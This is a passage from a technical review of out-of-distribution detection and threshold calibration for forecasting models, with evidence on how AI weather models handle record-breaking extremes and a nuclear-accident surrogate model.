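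This can improve the estimated shape of the data, but a single t still has one centre and ranks inputs by ellipses around it. In the storm example, it would have the same trouble as the Gaussian. A t model can do more when each class has its own scale matrix Ψ_c. With the same ν for every class, the score for class c is then

(ν + D) log(1 + δ_c/ν) + log |Ψ_c|,

which is minus twice the log density, up to a constant. The second term prevents a widely scattered class from claiming every distant input.

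### A covariance for each class

Estimating a separate covariance for every class takes a lot of data. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, get around this by letting the classes share information. Their model, a Dirichlet process mixture, always reserves some probability for a class that it has never seen. For a new feature vector z,

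P(known class c) ∝ N_c · p(z | examples of c), and P(new class) ∝ a · p(z),

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c, a is a constant that the developer sets, and p(z) is the density the model expects from a class before seeing any of its members.

They prove that the relative Mahalanobis distance approximates this calculation if all classes share one covariance, the class means are spread much more widely than the points within a class, and each class has many examples. This justifies the relative distance beyond its good benchmark results, but only under those conditions.

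The conditions don't fully hold in practice. For a Vision Transformer's features on ImageNet, the covariances of the 1,000 classes differed by more than sampling error could explain. Linderman and colleagues therefore gave each class its own covariance, with a prior that pulls it towards the shared one. They also tried two simpler versions. The diagonal version keeps only each feature's variance, and the coupled version adds a factor that can scale all of a class's variances together. The table gives AUROCs.

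| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 89.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Full covariance per class | 90.6% | 93.5% | 70.7% | 86.3% |
| Diagonal | 89.1% | 90.9% | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.3% | 90.7% | 81.0% | 90.7% |

The full version was best on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. On ImageNet it did much worse than the relative distance, probably because it overfitted. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, and an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images. In tests with fewer features, the full version stopped improving beyond about 128 features.

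The full and diagonal versions use Student t densities, but this doesn't make them suitable for heavy-tailed data. The model assumes that each class is Gaussian, and the t appears because the covariance is uncertain. As a class gets more examples, its t approaches a Gaussian, even if the real features have heavy tails.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Another option is to drop the covariance altogether and measure the ordinary distance from a new input to its kth nearest training vector, usually after normalising. This amounts to a rough density estimate. If r is that distance and the data locally fill m dimensions, the density is about

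k / (n · V_m · r^m),

where n is the number of training vectors and V_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. The score needs no assumption about the shape of the data, and it can recognise gaps between clusters that a single Gaussian would cover.

Scoring by distance to the kth nearest neighbour also handles the storm example, provided there have been enough storms. With 1,000 days on record, 100 of them stormy, and k = 50, the storm's 50th neighbour is another storm, so its score is about 0, while the broken sensor's is about 2.4. With only 20 storms on record, the 50th neighbour is an ordinary day, and the storm's score rises to 3.1, above the sensor's. Setting k = 10 brings the storm's score back below the sensor's. Rare events therefore need a small k, but a small k makes the score noisier and lets a few bad training records give a fault a low score.

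*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on every OOD set.

| OOD set | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.5% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
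| NINCO (near) | 80.7% | 68.5% | 79.3% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 87.8% | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| Textures (far) | 82.8% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 85.2% | 77.7% | 86.4% |

On the two near-OOD sets, though, both distances did worse than the model's confidence. The choice of network also matters, since Linderman and colleagues note that the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances perform best on the same benchmark with Vision Transformers.

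*COMBOOD* combines the nearest-neighbour distance on the normalised features of the layer before the output with the Mahalanobis distance on the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. Those values recover some of the information about magnitude that normalising discards. Before fitting the Gaussian, the method transforms them to make their distribution more symmetric. The combination beat nearest neighbours alone in most tests, all of which used images.

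### How rare false alarms have to be

A centre has to decide how many false alarms to allow, whichever score it uses. Suppose one forecast in 1,000 is truly OOD, and a detector catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 forecasts, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its 5,090 flags are correct, so a forecaster would check more than 50 flags for every OOD forecast it finds.

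A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 100 false alarms. If the detector still caught 95 OOD inputs, about half its flags would be correct. With the higher threshold, it would probably miss more OOD inputs, but if it caught only 48, about a third of its flags would still be correct. A centre that handles rare OOD inputs therefore needs a threshold far out in the tail of the familiar scores, where a Gaussian formula is least reliable.

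### Thresholds from a formula

The chi-squared threshold for an intended false-alarm rate α needs no calibration data, but heavy tails make it unreliable. In the earlier example of a multivariate t distribution with ten features and ν = 5, the threshold for α = 0.1% flagged 4.6% of familiar inputs.

Control charts from industrial quality control similarly set the limit three standard deviations above the mean score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses such charts with unsquared Mahalanobis distances to screen medical images. The limit would flag about 0.3% of familiar inputs with ten Gaussian features, but 1.6% with the t features. The charts distinguished chest X-rays from other kinds of image with up to 99.5% accuracy, but those images are so different that a misplaced limit may do little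 harm.

### Thresholds from calibration scores

A developer can instead sort the scores of n calibration inputs and take an empirical quantile. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 1,000 inputs, that is the 950th smallest score. Conformal calibration makes a small correction to this and turns it into a guarantee, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes for outlier detection. The threshold is the calibration score with rank

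⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, this is the 951st.

The proof assumes only that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest of the n + 1 scores, and at most a 5% chance of exceeding the one ranked 951st. The proof does not depend on the tail of the distribution, so the guarantee holds for heavy-tailed scores too.

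For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 calibration inputs are barely enough, because the formula sets the threshold at the largest score. With 998 inputs, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the detector never flags anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For any one set, the false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, confirmed this by drawing 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each from the house-number dataset. With a 10% target, the rates varied between sets almost exactly as the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

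Results are less reliable with smaller calibration sets and lower targets. In an example from *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a detector with a 10% target has a 60% chance of meeting it and a 90% chance of staying below 12%. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 0.1% target, the actual rate falls between 0.01% and 0.23% for eight out of ten calibration sets.

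Heavy tails don't affect that range, but they do affect the threshold. With ten-dimensional Gaussian features, the largest of 1,000 squared distances lies between about 27 and 35 in eight calibration sets out of ten. With the t features, it lies between about 114 and 407. An OOD input at a squared distance of 200 might be flagged or accepted depending on which storms happened to be in the calibration set.

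Developers who want a guarantee for their particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. Novello and colleagues apply a correction that keeps the false-alarm rate within its target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the calibration set size needed for a similar guarantee.

### Extrapolating the tail

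When there are too few large scores, extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from the ones available. Above a high enough starting level u, the tail of almost any common distribution comes close to a generalised Pareto distribution. If a share p of the scores exceeds u, the share that exceeds a higher value y is about

p · [1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the shape. A shape of 0 gives an exponential tail, a positive shape gives a power law, and a negative shape gives a tail with an upper limit. Solving for the value that a share α exceeds gives the threshold

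t = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1],

or t = u + σ log(p/α) when ξ = 0.

Suppose p = 5% of the scores exceed u and the target is α = 0.1%, so p/α = 50. With an exponential tail, the threshold is log 50 ≈ 3.9 scale units above u. With a shape parameter of 0.3, it is (50^0.3 − 1)/0.3 ≈ 7.4 scale units above u.

This works well for the t features. Their squared distances exceed 28.4 in 5% of cases and 60.3 in 1%. A Pareto curve through those two points, with the theoretical shape of 2/ν = 0.4, gives a 0.1% threshold of 162, and the true value is 161.5. An exponential curve through the same points gives 106, which would raise nearly three times as many false alarms as intended.

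In practice, developers have to estimate the shape. The top 5% of 1,000 calibration scores is 50 values, and if the true shape is 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18. Estimates one standard error below and above the true shape, 0.12 and 0.48, would put the threshold 5.0 and 11.5 scale units above u. Errors in the estimated scale would offset part of that difference, but the threshold would remain very uncertain.

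To allow for this uncertainty, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, estimate a confidence interval for a quantile slightly further out than the target and use its upper end as a cautious threshold. For a target of 0.1%, a developer could estimate the value that 0.05% of scores exceed and use the upper end of its 99.95% confidence interval. The false-alarm rate then stays below 0.1% if the confidence interval is accurate. The interval's accuracy depends on the Pareto approximation, so the result is no longer free of assumptions about the tail.

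The method was designed for forecast intervals and tested on one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow. It improved on ordinary conformal intervals, which were either infinitely wide or contained the true flow too rarely. A cautious threshold does more harm in OOD detection than in forecasting, because every increase in the threshold lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

Atienza and colleagues built a Pareto model into their OOD detector, SPADE. For each class, SPADE measures the distance from every training image to its kth nearest neighbour in that class, using normalised features, and fits a Pareto distribution to the largest of these distances. It flags a new image only if its distance is extreme for every class.

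On ImageNet, SPADE's AUROC was 78.0% on NINCO and 95.9% on Textures, compared with 79.3% and 96.1% for the plain nearest-neighbour distance. SPADE did slightly better on iNaturalist (85.3% against 84.6%) and slightly worse on the other four sets. This is expected because within a single class, the fitted curve always gives a larger distance a larger probability. The curves can change the ranking only through comparisons between classes, and each curve is fitted to far fewer images than the whole training set. SPADE performed better than nearest neighbours when the researchers discarded most of the training data. But its main purpose is to set the threshold correctly, which AUROC doesn't measure.

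### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs, and a detector that assigned scores at random could satisfy it. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a detector will catch any unfamiliar inputs, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also acknowledges.

Weather data also violate the assumption of exchangeability. A set of 1,000 forecasts made every six hours covers only 250 days, so it misses part of the year. Successive forecasts resemble each other, so a three-day storm contributes twelve similar scores, which carry much less information than scores from twelve separate storms. Climate change also shifts the data after calibration. For one Gaussian feature and a 1% target, moving the mean by half a standard deviation doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%. The extra flags are false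 alarms only if the centre counts the new climate as in-distribution. Pasche and colleagues also propose a weighted version of their method for data that change over time, which still requires someone to choose the weights.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only the overall false-alarm rate. If severe storms make up 1% of forecasts, a detector can flag every one of them along with 4% of all other forecasts and still have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A distance score is likely to produce this outcome because the storms have the largest distances.

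*Meteorologically-Informed Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of unevenness in forecast intervals. At a lead time of 18 hours, conformal intervals with a 70% target contained the true wind speed in only 47% of cases in which a cyclone was strengthening rapidly. Varying the target with the storm's strength and recent change raised this figure to 80%. The resulting intervals averaged 34 knots wide in these cases, compared with 40 knots for intervals with a fixed 95% target.

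For a detector, the corresponding remedy is to calibrate each class or weather regime separately. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) computes a p-value for each class, roughly the share of that class's calibration inputs that look at least as strange as the new input. It flags the input only if the p-value is below α for every class. A familiar input of any class then has at most probability α of being flagged.

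Setting a separate threshold for each weather regime would stop a detector from concentrating its false alarms on storms, but each regime would need its own calibration data. A false-alarm target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs per regime. With 40 severe storms, the lowest achievable target above zero is 1/41, or 2.4%. A centre could instead use a Pareto fit within the regime, but 40 storms are very few for estimating the shape parameter.

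### Overfitting the calibration set

Calibration inputs can represent new inputs only if they were not used to build the score. A network's features depend on the images it was trained on, so Haroush and colleagues require held-out data for their final step.

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be a failure of this kind in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. Their robot films pressure gauges, and the detector classifies each video as a successful reading, a known type of failure or an OOD case such as glare. They calibrated the thresholds with 45 videos of successes and 37 of failures, and compared seven scores. The Mahalanobis distance identified all 53 OOD test videos, whether they set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the calibration scores, the 95% quantile or the maximum.

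Despite this perfect result, the researchers warn that the distance was prone to overfitting the calibration set. Inverting a covariance matrix in so many dimensions was unstable, and the detector could reject valid videos merely because they looked different. Shrinkage and dimension reduction stabilized the distance but removed much of the separation between familiar and OOD videos. The researchers preferred a score based on the model's error in predicting the next frame. With the 90% threshold, this score correctly classified about 91% of the OOD videos, 92% of the failures and 91% of the successes.

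The results on familiar videos also call for caution. The Mahalanobis distance classified exactly 90%, 95% and 100% of the successes correctly at the three thresholds, which matches the quantiles used to set them. Scoring the calibration videos would produce almost the same figures. Ho and colleagues describe 45 successful test videos, but neither 90% nor 95% of 45 is a whole number, so the figures may come from a different set of videos. They don't claim the conformal guarantee, because they can't assume that calibration and test videos are exchangeable.

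A forecasting centre can guard against this by using separate periods to train the network, fit the score, set the threshold and check the false-alarm rate. The periods should be whole seasons or years, because a random split would put hours from the same storm in more than one set and make the false-alarm rate look better than it is.

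## How do forecasting models behave on extremes rarer than their training data?

A detector that flags unprecedented weather helps a forecasting centre only if the centre's model forecasts such weather badly. Studies disagree on whether models do. An experiment with tropical cyclones found a severe failure, and a study of record-breaking weather found AI models weaker than a physics-based one. Studies from October 2026 found AI models better on record heat. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted as unprecedented and how they scored the forecasts.

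### How an AI weather model learns

AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most train on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the centre's own model. AIFS predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Each prediction becomes an input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Training reduces the network's mean squared error, first on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on the centre's operational analyses (its best estimates of the weather at the time) for 2016–2022. The centre has run AIFS operationally since February 2025, alongside its physics-based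 Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

The IFS solves equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to record storms as well as ordinary ones. A learned model has only its training examples to learn from, and the relationships it picked up from weaker storms may still hold for stronger ones, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

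### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that required little enough compute to retrain many times. The air pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as the storm intensifies, so they treated a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics as roughly Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours as Category 5.

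The experiment used five training sets built from ERA5 for 1979–2015, with five networks trained on each from different random starting weights. The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023. For each storm, every network made 51 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
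| A random quarter of the samples, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All samples with strong tropical cyclones, also a quarter | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Samples with strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Intensification in all the Western Pacific test storms |
| Samples with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Intensification in all the North Atlantic test storms |

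The second row shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure in the third. In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a cyclone that was already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

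Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong ones. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) shows a similar gap in published models. Three leading systems predicted temperature one day ahead to within about 1°C, but their score for detecting heatwaves (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms) peaked below 0.5.

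The networks' training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but wind and pressure are related differently in those storms, and they didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones in that basin did about as well as those trained on everything. Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet can generalise between regions when the storms work in the same way. An event that sets a local record may therefore not be unprecedented for a model if its training set includes similar events elsewhere.

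A check for physical consistency would not have separated the good forecasts from the bad ones either. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones violated this balance about as much as forecasts based on the full training set.

The experiment shows the failure in one model and for one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect it in other AI weather models because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. The gap between the training and test storms was also unusually wide. The experiment removed all storms of Category 3 and above from the training data and then tested the model on Category 5, whereas most new records exceed the old ones by much less.

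### Why a mean forecast misses records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of events that broke the local heat, cold and wind records in ERA5 data for 1979–2017, according to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated how often these records were later broken and by how much. Their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. HRES, the single high-resolution run of the physics-based IFS, did better, and Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation.

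All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that this is a different kind of forecast from the one HRES gives. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as real weather.

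Underprediction that grows with the size of the record doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate. Suppose that, given everything known three days ahead, a day's temperature follows a Gaussian with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. About 16% of such days break the record. A model that predicts the mean perfectly forecasts 38°C for every such day, so it never predicts a record. Its forecast is 3°C too low when the temperature reaches 41°C and 5°C too low when it reaches 43°C.

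This explains why AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. If the actual temperature is y, the mean forecast has a squared error of (38 − y)². A physical run drawn independently from the same Gaussian has an expected squared error of (38 − y)² + 4, so a perfect mean forecast would beat a perfect single run on average, even on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage. It might forecast extremes too often, share errors with the data used to check it, or use better information. The AI forecasts might also be smoother than the true mean.

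### Scoring only the days with records

Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred favors a system that forecasts extremes too often, because it leaves out the false alarms. In the temperature example, a system that always forecasts 41°C has a mean squared error of about 0.8 on record days, compared with 10.1 for one that always forecasts the correct mean of 38°C. Over all days, its error is 13, compared with 4 for the correct mean. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an exaggerated forecast can score better than an honest one.

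To measure how much this matters, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on records over land in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. Zhongwei Zhang also led the original study of records. The table gives the results for heat and wind.

| Record | Model | Records missed | False alarms among forecast records | Forecast records per actual record |
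|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES misses fewer records than the AI models, partly because it forecasts more of them. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases where a record occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. They then scored every case with a squared error that concentrates on values beyond the record, and HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

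The second score is also biased. When a forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the record, it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss. A flood or storm service would usually want the reverse. The score also favours models trained on squared error.

To avoid both problems, Biegert and colleagues also converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the relationship between its past forecasts and the outcomes. This corrects forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold, and measures how much information they contain. After the conversion, HRES no longer consistently came first. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records, although Pangu-Weather's had the least, and most of the difference in the earlier scores came from how bold the forecasts of extremes were. The conversion used the same data as the test,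 so the results show the best that correction could achieve.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. The IFS also produces an ensemble, with about 50 members, so researchers can compare the two ensembles instead of comparing a mean with a single run.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They defined each record from ERA5 for 1979–2021, by place and month. Their main score for heat and wind is

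∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where u is the record, x is the actual value, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If no record occurs, the score penalises any probability that the forecast gave to one. If a record occurs, it penalises the forecast for giving too little probability to values that high. Averaging over all cases therefore counts both misses and false alarms.

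Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the IFS for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles scored 16–19% better at two days, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

They then raised the threshold beyond the old record by up to two standard deviations of the yearly extremes. For heat, the AI advantage at two days grew to 55–62%. This is limited evidence that the AI models can extrapolate, because only 28 cases went that far, some of them probably from the same heatwaves, and most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The IFS had forecast these extreme records about eight times as often as they occurred. When one did occur, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the IFS. The evidence for cold was better, because two standard deviations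 beyond the record, all four AI ensembles improved on the IFS in the cases where the extreme happened.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on record heat in the same year. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS, and GenCast scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

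A simple statistical correction fitted to past errors reduced the physics-based IFS ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%. The IFS had therefore missed many records because its forecasts were biased and too narrow, which a forecasting centre can partly fix without an AI model. The corrected IFS still had a worse Brier score than both AI ensembles.

The IFS's error went in opposite directions in the two studies. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many records at the most extreme threshold, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few, with records occurring about one and a half times as often as forecast. They used different thresholds and checked the forecasts against different data. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, and Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of HRES, which come from a newer version of the IFS.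 In the second study, ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and the HRES data 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

Models tend to do best against the kind of data they were trained on. The two AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested had further training on HRES data, and when checked against ERA5, they did worse than the IFS on records at some lead times. Weather stations offer a more independent check, although HRES and ERA5 also draw on station readings. Against 5,778 stations, both ensembles still beat the IFS on records, but by less than they did against HRES data. WeatherNext 2 was 10–19% better than the IFS and GenCast 7–16% better.

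The change from deterministic to probabilistic forecasts therefore explains only part of the conflict. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 and found that the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5, but larger errors when the same forecasts were checked against HRES data. On the wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so the AI models may have a real weakness in forecasting record winds.

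AI models also seem to have trouble with wind in tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the IFS did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that allowed a comparison. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds in the first days of the forecast, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

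The two AI models may have learned how cyclones behave, but from data in which cyclones are too weak, so their weak winds don't necessarily show a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and both models learned from it before their further training on HRES data. The winds they forecast fell between those in the two datasets. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that the models' wind speeds and pressures varied together much as they do in the HRES data, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88.

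None of these studies repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment with a probabilistic model. A local heat record may resemble weather from another region in the training data, just as FourCastNet's training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. A model could therefore forecast local records well and still fail on an event that has no counterpart anywhere in its training data.

### A snowstorm and a flood model

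Between 20 and 22 January 2025, a snowstorm broke records along the Gulf Coast of the United States. AIFS forecast the snowfall ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, and both forecast it accurately four days ahead. Moldovan and colleagues describe the storm as far outside the training data, with no clear counterpart in ERA5 or the operational analyses. They do not measure how unusual it was, and although heavy snow is rare on that coast, the training data included plenty of it elsewhere. They also chose the case to illustrate the model's abilities, and one success doesn't show how often AIFS forecasts such storms when none occurs. Still, if their description is right, AIFS accurately forecast a storm unlike any in its training data.

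A flood model can also be wrong when the weather is not extreme. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests such models with 37 small experiments called probes. Many of them change one input and check whether the output responds as physics requires. For example, warmer air must reduce runoff if rainfall stays the same, and adding a storm must not change the river's flow on earlier days. A pre-trained flood-forecasting network failed 6 of the 11 probes that need only its runoff forecasts.

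The probes use artificial weather, which may be unfamiliar to the network. But this probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because the 22 process-based models, which use explicit equations for how water moves, passed only 76% of their probes, compared with 74% for the AI models. The usual accuracy scores can miss such errors. In one test, a simple model that lost 15% of its water still scored 0.93 on a standard measure of fit to river flow, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for a version that lost no water.

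### New events and familiar inputs

Unusual inputs and inputs that a model forecasts badly overlap only partly. A detector could correctly flag the Gulf Coast snowstorm as unusual and send the forecast to a human even though the forecast was good. It could also accept an ordinary rainy day on which the flood model responds wrongly to a change in temperature.

In the cyclone experiment, detection also depends on when the forecast starts, because a detector scores the starting conditions, not the event that follows. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast one day after a cyclone had passed the 988 hPa limit, the input was already outside the training data, and a good distance score might have flagged it. When they started one day before, the pressure was still within the training range. The networks trained without strong cyclones then predicted a storm that barely left that range, so neither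 the input nor the forecast gave much sign of the Category 5 cyclone to come.

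## Does a large distance identify the forecasts that will be wrong?

Few studies have compared the distance of a model's inputs or outputs with the model's errors. The most direct evidence comes from a network that simulates nuclear accidents. For that network, a large distance identified the runs that failed outright, but it was little better than chance at identifying runs with serious errors in the reactor's temperature. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for weather or flood forecasts using a distance on learned features.

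### A simulator of nuclear accidents

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate MAAP, a physics-based program that simulates severe accidents in nuclear power plants. MAAP is too slow for safety studies that need tens of thousands of simulated accidents, so the researchers wanted a fast substitute and a way to decide which of the substitute's runs to redo with MAAP. They used 11,000 MAAP simulations of one kind of accident at one reactor design and kept 1,100 for testing.

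The network works much like an AI weather model. It takes ten pressures, temperatures and water levels at ten successive times, predicts what they will be 15 minutes later, and feeds each prediction back in as an input. A 72-hour run takes 279 steps. The network also receives the actual times when pumps stop and operators intervene, which would be unknown in a real forecast.

The distance score uses the finished run. Let ŷ_t be the ten predicted values at step t, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the 2.9 million states in the simulations not kept for testing. The score is

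(1/T) · Σ_t √[(ŷ_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (ŷ_t − μ)],

where T is the number of steps, Σ_t means the sum over steps and Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance. This is the unsquared Mahalanobis distance averaged over the run. It measures predicted physical quantities, not the network's hidden features, so the result doesn't carry over directly to detectors that use features. With ten quantities and millions of examples, the covariance is also much easier to estimate than it would be for hundreds of features.

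Jeong and colleagues counted a run as failed if its squared error was larger than that of a constant forecast set at each quantity's average over the run. By this definition, 35 of the 1,100 test runs failed, and the distance separated them from the others with an AUROC of 0.895. They then set a threshold at the 40th percentile of the scores from half of the test runs and applied it to the other 550. This rule accepted 202 runs, none of which had failed, and sent the other 348 back to MAAP, including all 18 failures. Accepting 202 runs at random would have let through six or seven failures on average. The rule also accepted no failed runs with three more networks trained from different random starting weights.

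The 40% threshold accepted no failed runs, but only about 5% of the runs it sent back had failed. That may be acceptable when a computer program redoes the work, but a forecaster would find it hard to keep checking so many false alarms. Two looser thresholds accepted between five and eight failures per network. The researchers also chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same test runs, so it may accept some failures on new ones.

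The distance was much worse at identifying errors in the highest temperature at the core's exit, which matter more to reactor safety. The researchers counted a violation if a run's peak differed from MAAP's by more than 100 K, if the two runs reached 1,477 K more than an hour apart, or if only one of them reached it. The distance's AUROC for detecting runs with a violation was 0.579. On average over the four networks, 8.8% of the accepted runs contained a violation, compared with 21.3% of all runs for the main network. The run with the worst overall fit had a distance of 6.25, far above the threshold of 2.25, yet its peak temperature was within 40 K of MAAP's.

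Averaging the distance over time is one likely reason. Suppose a run has a distance of 2 at 270 steps and a distance of 8 at the other nine steps, which cover a little over two hours. Its average is 2.19, so the threshold accepts it, although those two hours might contain the temperature peak. A forecasting centre that averaged over a ten-day forecast could miss a short storm in the same way. Scoring each run by its largest distance would avoid this, but a single unusual step could then flag an accurate run.

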